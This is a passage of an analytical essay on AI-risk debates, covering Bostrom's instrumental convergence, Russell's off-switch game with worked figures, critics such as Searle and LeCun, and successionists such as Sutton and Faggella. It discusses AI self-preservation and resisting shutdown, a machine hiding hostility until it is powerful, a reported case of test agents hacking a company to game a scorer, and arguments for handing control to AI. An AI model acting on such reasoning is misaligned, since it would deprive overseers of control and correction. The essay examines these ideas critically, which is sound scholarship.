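Lanier's objection still applies to much of the software that people write line by line. But today's AI systems acquire most of their abilities through training, in which a fairly short program adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. With this method, more hardware often does produce abilities that smaller systems lack. The methods have also improved quickly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012.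 Kurzweil was therefore closer to the truth on the main practical question, though he could not explain why when Holland asked him. Lanier's remark about unexplained failures has held up better, because nobody can read a trained network's billions of numbers as a programmer reads code.

Lanier also argued that people lower their idea of a person to make machines look intelligent. He pointed out that a judge in a Turing test may be fooled because the machine has become more like a person or because the judge has come to expect less of people. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 partly support him, since a slangy or colloquial style did much to convince the judges. A machine can pass such a test because the judge has a poor idea of what makes someone human. Someone who counts a chatbot as a close friend, as Altman did, similarly expects less of friendship, because only one party has needs.

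But AI systems solved Olympiad problems at gold-medal level without anyone having to think less of people, because a proof is correct or incorrect whatever its checker believes about human nature. Lanier's warning therefore applies to machines that imitate people, but not to machines that solve problems with checkable answers. It also applies to anyone who concludes from those solutions that solving problems is all a person does. His objections to the first three beliefs are philosophical, so progress on mathematics tests cannot settle them.

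### The singularity as religion

Lanier objected to dogma, while Geraci focused on the story. In a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both titled *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci argued that Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts share a pattern with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings such as the Book of Revelation.

| Element | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Machine minds against weak flesh |
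| Alienation | Believers under unjust rulers | Minds confined to slow, mortal bodies |
| A new world | The kingdom of God | A universe full of computation |
| New bodies | The imperishable bodies of the resurrected | Robot bodies or uploaded minds |

The likeness is closest in the last row. Paul told the Corinthians that flesh and blood could not inherit the kingdom of God and that believers would be changed, and Moravec's surgeon makes a similar change with instruments. But no god appears in Moravec's or Kurzweil's account, where evolution and technical progress guarantee the outcome instead. Neither account has a last judgment that rewards the good, although Thelot (2026) suggests in *The AI Apocalypse* that only people who can afford the machines will be saved.

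A shared pattern is a reason to look for a shared origin, but people who fear death could invent similar hopes independently, so historians also need evidence that one writer learned from another. In this case they have a little. At Stanford, Moravec quoted the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who said that mankind could not stay in its cradle for ever. As a young man, Tsiolkovsky had known Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Orthodox thinker who wanted science to raise the dead. One quotation does not make Moravec a follower of Fedorov, but it is the kind of evidence needed to argue for a shared origin.

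Thelot goes further and applies the comparison to people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. The essay lists six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow, because true stories can fit the pattern as well as false ones. The campaign against smallpox fits it fairly well, with a terrible disease, a promise to end it, years of struggle and a rescue by vaccine, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the world free of smallpox. Joy had avoided Thelot's mistake by judging Kaczynski's reasoning separately from the man.

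Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. That record is a good reason to distrust any new date calculated from scripture. It is much weaker evidence about a forecast based on the price of computing, which is better judged by Kurzweil's own missed predictions.

The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight other people should give to the believers. If Kurzweil expects immortality because he longs for it, his confidence should not persuade anyone, though his graphs might. Wishful thinking should also affect the dates people predict. Kelly later used the name "Maes-Garreau law" for the suspicion that futurists predict the great change for just before they expect to die. Stuart Armstrong, who organised the gradings of Kurzweil's forecasts, and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) by comparing predictions of AI with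 the ages of the people who made them. They found no sign of the pattern, but more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which suggests that many forecasters had little to go on.

A more direct test of Lanier's charge of dogma is whether believers say what would prove them wrong. Moravec named a failure in robotics that would refute him. Kurzweil gave dates for his forecasts and bet money on one of them, which dogmatists seldom do, but he graded his own forecasts far more generously than outside volunteers did.

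## Russell's Human Compatible: danger without consciousness or hostility

The philosopher John Searle dismissed talk of people turning into robots in the hotel bar where Bill Joy first became alarmed, saying that robots could not be conscious. In 2014 he gave much the same answer to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had restated the old fear of thinking machines without assuming that the machines would be conscious or hateful. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thought the danger was real. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he traced it to the way AI researchers, himself included, had defined an intelligent machine, and he proposed building a different kind.

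### Bostrom's two claims

Bostrom (2012) made the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, two years before his book. He began by warning readers not to imagine machines as people, and borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive and didn't consider whether an insect would. Someone who expects a machine to be proud or resentful because clever people often are makes the same mistake. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher, argued in a lecture that science fiction had helped to motivate the revival of the idea of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. He may be right, but Bostrom tried, with his two claims, to make the argument without relying on science fiction plots.

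His first claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could be brilliant at finding means to ends and have no goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi.

Bostrom argued that a very clever mind could still pursue a pointless goal, though many people feel that it would notice the pointlessness. He used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could arrange his appointments as cleverly as anyone. Bostrom added that even if some moral truths would move anybody who fully grasped them, a machine might plan superbly without grasping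 them.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom went further and guessed that a machine that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That was reasonable when people expected programmers to write the goal down, since "calculate pi" takes one line. The guess is less obviously right today, because companies train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing and nobody writes a final goal into them.

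The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom listed five: staying in existence, keeping its final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. The pi machine can calculate more digits with more computers, and it will calculate no more if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives", but Bostrom thought the word misleading. Most people fill in their tax returns because failing to do so would interfere with their other goals, not because they have a drive to fill them in.

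A machine with a modest goal might still acquire more and more resources. In one of Bostrom's footnotes, a machine has to make 32 paperclips and makes them. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking and acquires more equipment to check with. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside and no other action would serve its goal better, the machine never stops. A small charge for electricity would stop it, so the example shows how a harmless goal can go wrong, but not that every goal will.

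Bostrom himself allowed for exceptions. An agent with good advisers may not need to become cleverer, and one that lacks the technology to use more resources may not bother to collect them. He claimed that agents have reasons to seek these things, but other reasons can outweigh them. The claim becomes frightening mainly when a machine has no serious rivals and can take what it wants with little effort. If its goal were to calculate digits of pi, such a machine might cooperate with people while this produced more digits, then turn on them once it expected to get more by destroying them. Bostrom therefore thought that good behaviour by a machine that still needs people is poor evidence of how it would behave later.

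### Searle on motives

Searle reviewed Bostrom's book in *The New York Review of Books*, and began his argument with a computer adding two and two. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarizes him as holding that the output is insignificant until a person interprets it as 4, so the computer doesn't really compute anything on its own. In his view, a computer's calculation exists only relative to an observer, while human consciousness exists whatever anyone thinks about it.

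In passages quoted in Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014), Searle wrote that anyone worried about a malicious superintelligence has to show that its malicious motivation is real. He argued that it cannot be real without consciousness, and concluded that computers rising up and killing people "all by themselves" was not a real danger. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers, like any other tool, endanger people only when other people misuse them.

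Hibbard, an AI researcher at the University of Wisconsin, thought Searle was wrong, because the danger lies in what a machine does. Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thought the cars were hostile. Russell made the point in *Human Compatible* with a thought experiment. Suppose you study a program and work out that, when someone runs it, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program will be conscious, or that it won't, would give you no reason to change your prediction.

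Searle had conceded most of this. He wrote that if a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody need care whether it is conscious. But winning at chess already involves finding means to an end against an opponent who is trying to prevent it, and a program can do this without, strictly speaking, wanting to win. Bostrom needed "goal" only in this limited sense, meaning whatever outcome a system's plans reliably lead to, and he had explicitly allowed for a superintelligence with nothing resembling human beliefs or desires.

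Searle's argument works against Skynet if Skynet is supposed to hate people. It is also a useful reminder that people can't blame a disaster on a machine that feels nothing. But a disaster can happen without a malicious machine or a person misusing one. In Norbert Wiener's example, a bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what the manager asked. Hibbard added that companies and countries would use superintelligent machines to compete with each other, and that competition would make them careless about such dangers.

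### Pinker and LeCun on dominance

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker raised a different objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence and the desire to dominate often go together in humans because we evolved through competition, but being able to solve problems doesn't create that desire. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They compared intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't give it the urge to do so. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Since AI did not evolve by natural selection, LeCun and Zador saw no reason for it to have a survival instinct, and wrote that its intelligence "can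 serve whatever goals we set for it".

That sentence is nearly the same as Bostrom's first claim, so both sides agree that intelligence and goals are separate. Bostrom's second claim was meant for the kind of machines LeCun and Zador described, which have no instincts and pursue only the goals people give them. The elephants, like the gorillas, lost most of their land to people who had no particular wish to dominate them.

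Russell's short answer is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell expanded on it with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee and a person who might switch it off on the way. The robot needs no survival instinct to plan to disable that person first. If it can do so, that gives it the best chance of delivering the coffee, however small the risk of being switched off.

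LeCun replied that the robot would have no further reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that only very incompetent engineers would build a powerful machine without putting safeguards into its goal and a way to add more when they noticed bad behaviour. In making this second point, he accepts that the plan follows from the goal. He may be right about ordinary robots, which people can correct many times before one becomes dangerous. But adding a safeguard later means changing the machine's goal, and by Bostrom's argument the machine has a reason to prevent that. The engineers would have to ensure that they could still change the goal before the machine was capable enough to stop them.

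The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that such a machine made sense. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she blamed the fear on "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". She thought human intelligence might be an integrated whole, with problem-solving inseparable from common sense, feelings and values. In her view, a superintelligent machine that wiped out humanity to reduce carbon emissions would have misunderstood its instructions in a way no intelligent person could. Pinker had made the same objection to the idea of a brilliant machine that takes its instructions far too literally.

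Today's chatbots support half of Mitchell's argument. They usually understand what people mean, including what people leave unsaid, so it now seems less plausible that a superhuman machine would misunderstand an ordinary request. But a machine may understand a request without pursuing what the person wanted, just as a tax lawyer may understand what Parliament intended and still look for a way around it. Mitchell would need to show that understanding people's values makes a mind adopt them, and many people understand values they don't adopt.

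In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. If so, the break-in was a means to a better score. That fits the coffee robot much better than Skynet, since the agents could seriously harm a company without bearing it any ill will. However, they were taking a test of hacking skills, so the incident is weak evidence that a machine with a quite different goal, such as fetching coffee, would break into computers. The incident also can't settle whether the agents were hostile to anyone, which is a separate question from whether they felt anything. METR relied largely on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may leave out some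 of what drove them, and it did not investigate whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell thought the trouble began with what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it does whatever best achieves it. His textbook had taught this model to generations of students. It works only if people state the objective correctly, and Russell agreed with Wiener that they often won't. He proposed three principles instead:

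1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them chiefly from how people behave.

Preferences here include everything people care about, not just what they ask for. Under these principles, a machine would treat a request for coffee as evidence that someone would like a cup at a normal price, not as an order to get coffee regardless of the harm to others. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws were supposed to work in every situation from the day a robot left the factory, whereas Russell's machine would have to keep learning what counts as harm.

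The second principle is unusual because engineers normally regard uncertainty as a defect. Russell and his colleagues argued that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, studied this with a simple game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is the best outcome for the person, but it is uncertain exactly what she would prefer. The robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting her, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

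Suppose a household robot is considering clearing out the garage. It estimates a 0.7 probability that this would please the owner, worth +40 to her, and a 0.3 probability that it would throw away things she treasures, worth −60. Switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 28 − 18 = 10.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits and she judges correctly, the expected value is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28.

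Waiting for the person's decision beats acting by 18, the expected harm she prevents. If she lets the robot go ahead, it can infer that the action is good for her, and if she switches it off, that the action is bad for her, so either decision serves the robot's goal. When she always judges correctly, the gain from waiting is never negative and equals the smaller of the expected benefit (28 here) and the expected harm (18), because without her the robot would have to either accept the harm or give up the benefit.

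This works because the robot learns something about the action from the owner's decision. Lightning could also turn the robot off, but it would strike whether or not clearing the garage was a good idea. A robot built this way therefore has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from its owner. Earlier researchers had tried to make a machine indifferent to its off switch, and found that at best it would be indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off for no reason.

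The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the person's judgment. The next table keeps the values of +40 and −60 but raises the robot's confidence that she would be pleased. In the last column, she makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Gain from waiting if she is always right | Gain from waiting if she is right 9 times in 10 |
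|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 18 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 39 | 0.6 | −3.4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | −4 |

If a person never makes mistakes, a robot that is certain what she wants neither gains nor loses by waiting for her decision. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does better by ignoring her once it is more than about 93 percent sure that she would want it to act. Her mistakes can also cancel the benefit of waiting when the robot is less sure. In the original example, where it is 70 percent sure, waiting is worth less than acting if she is right less than about 61 percent of the time. The paper makes the more favorable assumption that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but still concludes that a machine certain about what people want will defer to them only if they never err.

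Sometimes that is what people would want. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows where it is supposed to go and the toddler can't tell whether anything is wrong. But in this example the car decides whether its passenger is fit to be in charge. Russell's machine obeys because it has worked out that obeying is good for people, so a sufficiently confident machine could decide that no human is fit to be in charge.

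Yudkowsky and others have objected that a machine that keeps learning about human preferences should become less uncertain about them, so its reason to leave the off switch alone will shrink. Russell would answer that it should never become certain, because human preferences are complicated, often inconsistent and liable to change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a machine that knew someone's preferences perfectly might not know some fact that the person knew, and so might still need correcting.

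An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but engineers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what its owner wants can't tell which actions are worth proposing. The paper found that when designers exaggerated a machine's uncertainty, it became more likely to wait but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

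*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out another simplifying assumption of the game, that the person knows the value of the action and the robot does not. That is plausible for the garage, since she knows which boxes matter to her, but much less so if a superintelligence proposes to redesign the electricity grid. She would still know better than the machine what she cares about, but she would depend on it to tell her what the new grid would do. As in chess, a large enough gap in ability would make most of her corrections mistakes, which would weaken the machine's reason to wait. The paper also assumes that her decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

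The game also doesn't explain how to give a real machine the aim of satisfying human preferences. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which resembles Russell's third principle, but the usual method turns those ratings into a scoring system and trains the chatbot to score well on it, much as in the standard model. The mathematics shows that a machine of the right kind would have a reason to accept correction, which is more than Asimov's laws or LeCun's safeguards offered, but nobody has yet shown how to build a capable machine of that kind.

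### Shneiderman's tools

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wants machines that never have to decide whether to defer. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) criticised an influential 1978 scale that ranked systems in ten steps from full human control to full automation. On that scale, more automation always means less human control. He proposed measuring automation and human control separately and aiming for high levels of both.

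One example in Shneiderman's *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022) is a programmable thermostat, which runs the heating from minute to minute and gives a homeowner better control of the temperature. A digital camera sets the focus and aperture while the photographer chooses the picture. Mars rovers avoid rocks by themselves, but people on Earth decide where to send them. In each case a person sets the goal and can override the machine, as firefighters can take over a lift.

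*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page from HCIL, the laboratory that Shneiderman founded, recommends design models that include "supertools" and "active appliances". Shneiderman resists calling an AI a teammate or partner, according to *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026). J. C. R. Licklider, by contrast, saw the computer as a partner that might one day do without the person. Shneiderman is closer to the character in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* who thought of machines as extra limbs. Responsibility is part of his reason. In slides for a 2021 talk, he stressed that only humans are legally and morally liable.

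If engineers kept to tools of this kind, Russell's problem would hardly arise, because a camera has no long-term plan that switching it off would spoil. The thermostat shows that automation can increase control, but not that it always will. It is an easy case because the owner can feel whether the room is warm and can take her time deciding without serious harm. The Boeing 737 MAX, which Shneiderman himself cites as a warning against excessive automation, was a harder case. Its software, though far simpler than a chatbot, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, and the pilots failed to regain control before two crashes that killed 346 people.

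Companies are also selling agents, which take a goal and work towards it for hours, because many customers would rather hand over a whole job than operate a better tool. Shneiderman can reply that designers could choose differently. His answer is weaker if agents become cleverer than their users, but ZDNET's review of his 2022 book described him as sceptical that AI would surpass human intelligence or even imitate it successfully.

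Shneiderman does not think that people should always have final control. He asks whether cars should be unable to exceed the speed limit by more than 20 miles an hour, which would save many lives but might delay a parent driving an injured child to hospital. Russell's example of the toddler raises the same difficulty, since a machine that always obeys will sometimes obey someone who should not be in charge. Shneiderman would have designers decide such cases in advance, so that buyers can see the decision and reject the car. Russell's machine would decide during the drive, using its own estimate of what the driver really wants and how far to trust her judgment. It would probably let the parent speed in an emergency more often than a fixed limit would, but she could not know beforehand whether the car would let her.

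## The successionists: the case for handing the future to AI

Stuart Russell and Ben Shneiderman disagree about how machines should serve people, but both assume that machines should. Successionists instead hope that AI will inherit the future, as Hans Moravec did in 1988, and some accept that humans may not survive. Those who have revived this hope since about 2015 include a founder of Google and a Turing Award winner.

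### Page and Musk

Google co-founder Larry Page was a close friend of Elon Musk until they argued about AI at a party in Napa Valley. Most accounts date the quarrel to 2015, though Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013. The physicist Max Tegmark heard the argument and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the result would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that such minds would not destroy everything people care about. Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who treats other beings as inferior merely because of what kind of being they are.

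Musk told the story again in a December 2026 interview with the American magazine *Tablet*. According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), he said the disagreement led him to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had the money, the computers and many of the best AI researchers. He has since sued OpenAI and runs a competitor, so he has a reason to describe its founding this way. Page does not seem to have given his own version in public. Tegmark's account supports Musk's on the insult and on Page's general position, but it does not show that Page wanted people to die out. Page expected free digital minds to be benign, but he could have believed that without being content for them to replace humanity.

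### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta has defended succession more openly. He helped to develop reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and he shared the Turing Award announced in March 2025. That September he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree on how it should be run.
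2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.
5. So succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable.

The conclusion is broader than it first sounds, because "augmented humans" covers Ray Kurzweil's merger as well as Moravec's robots. The first and fourth steps are less certain than Sutton made them sound. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since, although no world government forbids it. AI offers far more money and military power than cloning does, so it is much harder to stop, but that doesn't make it inevitable. As for the fourth step, politicians decided what to do with the atomic bomb, even though some of the cleverest people alive had built it.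 Sutton could reply that a superintelligence would be much further ahead of politicians than any physicist was.

Even if all four steps are right, people still need a reason to welcome the result. Inevitability alone is not enough, since doctors treat pneumonia even though every patient eventually dies. Sutton partly recognised this when he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. But the abstract of one of his talks, in *The future of AI*, describes AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced" with courage and pride. The abstract gives no argument for that inference.

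A successionist might answer that fighting the inevitable wastes effort, and that people who refuse to take part will have no influence over how it happens. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit quotes this line in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) as an example of how people make human obsolescence look inevitable. The founders' framing ignores when the handover happens and what kind of successor takes over. If it happens in 2060 instead of 2040, about eight billion people get twenty more years to run their own affairs and to learn what they would be handing over to.

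Sutton also doubts that people have much control to lose. He pointed out to Patel that most of humanity has no say over atom bombs or even its own governments. *Richard Sutton*, an interview with him on the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella's podcast, has the title "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". But people without power have sometimes won it, usually because their rulers needed their labour, taxes or soldiers, and a superintelligence with robots would need none of these.

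It is hard to tell how far Sutton would go. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay in *The Wall Street Journal* whose author asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," he began. Yet he told Patel it was very important that any change be voluntary, not imposed on people. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an investor asked whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company, Oak Lab, succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," he said, and predicted a more exciting world for humans. He had been talking to the same investors about funding that day, which makes the reassurance a little less convincing. His remark about voluntary change raises a bigger difficulty, because succession can't be voluntary for people who object to it if it will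 happen whatever anyone does.

### Verdon and thermodynamics

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, based the argument for inevitability on physics. In 2022, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, he helped to start effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", whose name plays on effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible. In founding notes quoted by Kulveit, Verdon claimed that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. Life does this, and intelligent civilisations do it on a larger scale. One goal of e/acc is to speed up this process.

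Verdon cites a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares a process with the same process running backwards. If a process produces entropy *S*, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, it is e^*S* times as likely as its reverse. When *S* is 10, the ratio is about 22,000. For a breaking egg, *S* is so large that nobody will ever see one unbreak. But Verdon needs a comparison between different futures, such as breaking the egg and leaving it in the fridge, and the theorem does not provide one. The physicist Jeremy England, whom he also cites, has tried to extend such results in that direction. England proposes that matter under a steady supply of energy may, in the right conditions, settle into forms that absorb the energy well. This is an interesting hypothesis about the origin of life, but it is far from a law that favours AI companies.

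Such a law also wouldn't establish what people should want. The sun turns free energy into entropy about twenty trillion times as fast as human civilisation does, but nobody thinks this makes the sun admirable. Verdon could reply that he values complex, growing life rather than heat, but he would then have to argue for that value without relying on the law.

His notes say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence. That position allows AI to replace humans but doesn't require it, and many people who adopted the label wanted only faster technology and less regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen listed Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but he also wrote there that people are and always will be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Taken at his word, Andreessen holds the human-centred view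 and wants technology to advance quickly.

### The point of view of the universe

In making his positive case, Sutton asked Patel to "take the point of view of the universe" and described four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Animals and people are replicators, able to make other intelligent beings without understanding how intelligence works. Sutton expects designed minds to differ because their makers will understand them and can change them at will. He thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

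As an argument, this would run roughly as follows:

1. What matters is how far intelligence or consciousness develops in the universe, whoever has it.
2. AI can take this development much further than people can.
3. People who insisted on staying in charge would hold it back.
4. So people should let AI have the future.

Sutton's contrast between design and replication does not fit his own research very well. His best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argues that AI researchers should stop building human knowledge into their systems and let the systems learn. The people who build such a system would understand how it learns but not necessarily what it has learned, which puts them in roughly the same position as parents.

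The argument depends mostly on its first premise. The phrase "the point of view of the universe" comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who used it to say that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Sidgwick's principle doesn't rank anyone by intelligence, and it counts the good of eight billion humans. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, doubted that such a point of view exists. He thought that things are important to people, and that asking what is important to the universe is a mistake left over from religion. If he was right, nobody can justify removing the people who value things by appealing to a value that exists without them.

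Successionists can reasonably reply that the machines would value things too. If an AI has experiences and cares how its life goes, its life matters to it whether or not anyone else approves, just as a human life does. But the case then depends on whether the machines are conscious, and Sutton hardly mentioned consciousness to Patel. Roger Penrose had already warned that Moravec's heirs might be "insentient robots". If people wrongly judged the machines to be conscious and let them take over, nobody would be left who could notice the mistake and correct it.

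Even someone who accepts all three premises has little reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom calculated how much value delay would lose if the aim is to fill the universe with worthwhile lives. If the resources of space last a billion years and yield the same value every year, a delay of ten million years loses one percent of the total. Raising the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point gains as much. On these assumptions, a century spent finding out whether machines can be conscious would lose almost none of that value, so people who judge the future by the total value in the universe should be more willing to wait than anyone else in the debate.

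### A worthy successor

Faggella, who interviewed Sutton, does make the case depend on what the machines are like. He describes his podcast as asking what comes after man and how to "define and create a worthy successor". He means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, and not humanity, decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the theme. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel reported on people who share this hope and called for a new humanism to oppose them.

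Faggella's language can be brutal. Kulveit quotes him as writing that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on earth. But Faggella's position is more careful than Verdon's. He argues that companies racing each other are likely to produce an *unworthy* successor, and he has called for international coordination to prevent this. An opponent of succession could support nearly everything he wants governments to do in the next ten years.

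It would be hard to know when a worthy successor had arrived, because people would have to judge a mind far cleverer than their own, and it would have every opportunity to influence their judgment. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some users of GPT-4o, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2024, became emotionally dependent on it and campaigned for AI rights, but few people would want it to run the future. Later systems will be more persuasive, whether or not they are wiser, so people could judge one worthy only because it had persuaded them.

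Kulveit also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some handover might be desirable one day, then drawing the bolder conclusion that whatever handover happens if nobody prevents it will be good. This is a fair description of Sutton's abstract, but not of Faggella's view, which is that carrying on as usual will probably produce a bad successor.

### Machines as children

Moravec called robots humanity's children, and Sutton has built an argument on the comparison. In the passage Slashdot quotes, he asked whether parents would want a button to switch off a misbehaving child. His reasoning seems to be that people make and teach AIs as parents do children. Good parents give up control as their children grow, and are glad when the children outdo them. On this view, people should give up control of AI and be glad when it takes over.

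Most parents would be horrified by the button, but societies still use laws and police to restrain grown children who attack others. Even a close likeness between AIs and children would therefore not show that AIs should be beyond control. The most important difference is that parents expect to grow old among their children, who do not normally need them dead in order to inherit. Some parents do die to save a child, but they choose this only for themselves, not for other families. Kulveit adds that most people want their own children to inherit the future, and that successionism would deny them this.

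Patel pressed Sutton on the values humanity's AI children would have. He said that people who expected the next generation of humans to be Nazis would not hand it power just because it was kin. He compared alignment to raising children well, which means teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said people could still give their children a good education. Sutton agreed that parents teach general principles, but he expected children to develop values that would seem strange to their grandparents.

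Earlier in the same conversation, Sutton had described a danger for an AI that sends out a copy of itself to learn something and then absorbs what the copy has learned. He warned that this material could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that it "could be your destruction rather than your increment in knowledge". He was right to worry, but people have the same reason to check what they let into their civilisation. Sutton nevertheless called it a sense of entitlement when they insist that the future must go their way.

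He also said that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers. If so, kinship cannot be a reason for the handover, because someone who chooses to regard them as strangers has not made a mistake.

### The charge of species prejudice

Page's insult condenses a fourth argument:

1. It is wrong to give someone's interests less weight because of race or sex, since neither makes the interests matter less.
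2. Being made of flesh or silicon doesn't make them matter less either.
3. People who insist that humans must keep the future give the interests of AIs less weight because of what AIs are made of.
4. So insisting on it is wrong.

Williams offered one way to resist the case for succession. He imagined aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and much wiser than people, and who conclude that the universe would be better without humanity. He thought the only reasonable question for a human who heard their argument was "Which side are you on?" People favor their families without thinking them objectively superior, and he defended a similar loyalty to human beings. Musk appeals to the same loyalty when he says he is on the human team.

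Racists also say they are only being loyal to their own kind, so Williams's defence needs a limit. Parents may spend their money on their own children's education, but they may not harm other children to give their own an advantage. Similarly, loyalty to humans might justify keeping the earth for people, but not cruelty to a machine that can suffer.

Another answer doesn't depend on loyalty. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word "speciesism" famous in the 1970s, asked people to give equal consideration to equal interests. On his principle, a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a mathematician, and being the cleverest species doesn't entitle it to take everything. Equal consideration also protects human interests, including the interest in staying alive. Faggella wants minds that stand above man "as man is above rodents", in another phrase Kulveit quotes. A consistent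 opponent of speciesism would object to that ranking, because people have used it to justify what they do to rodents.

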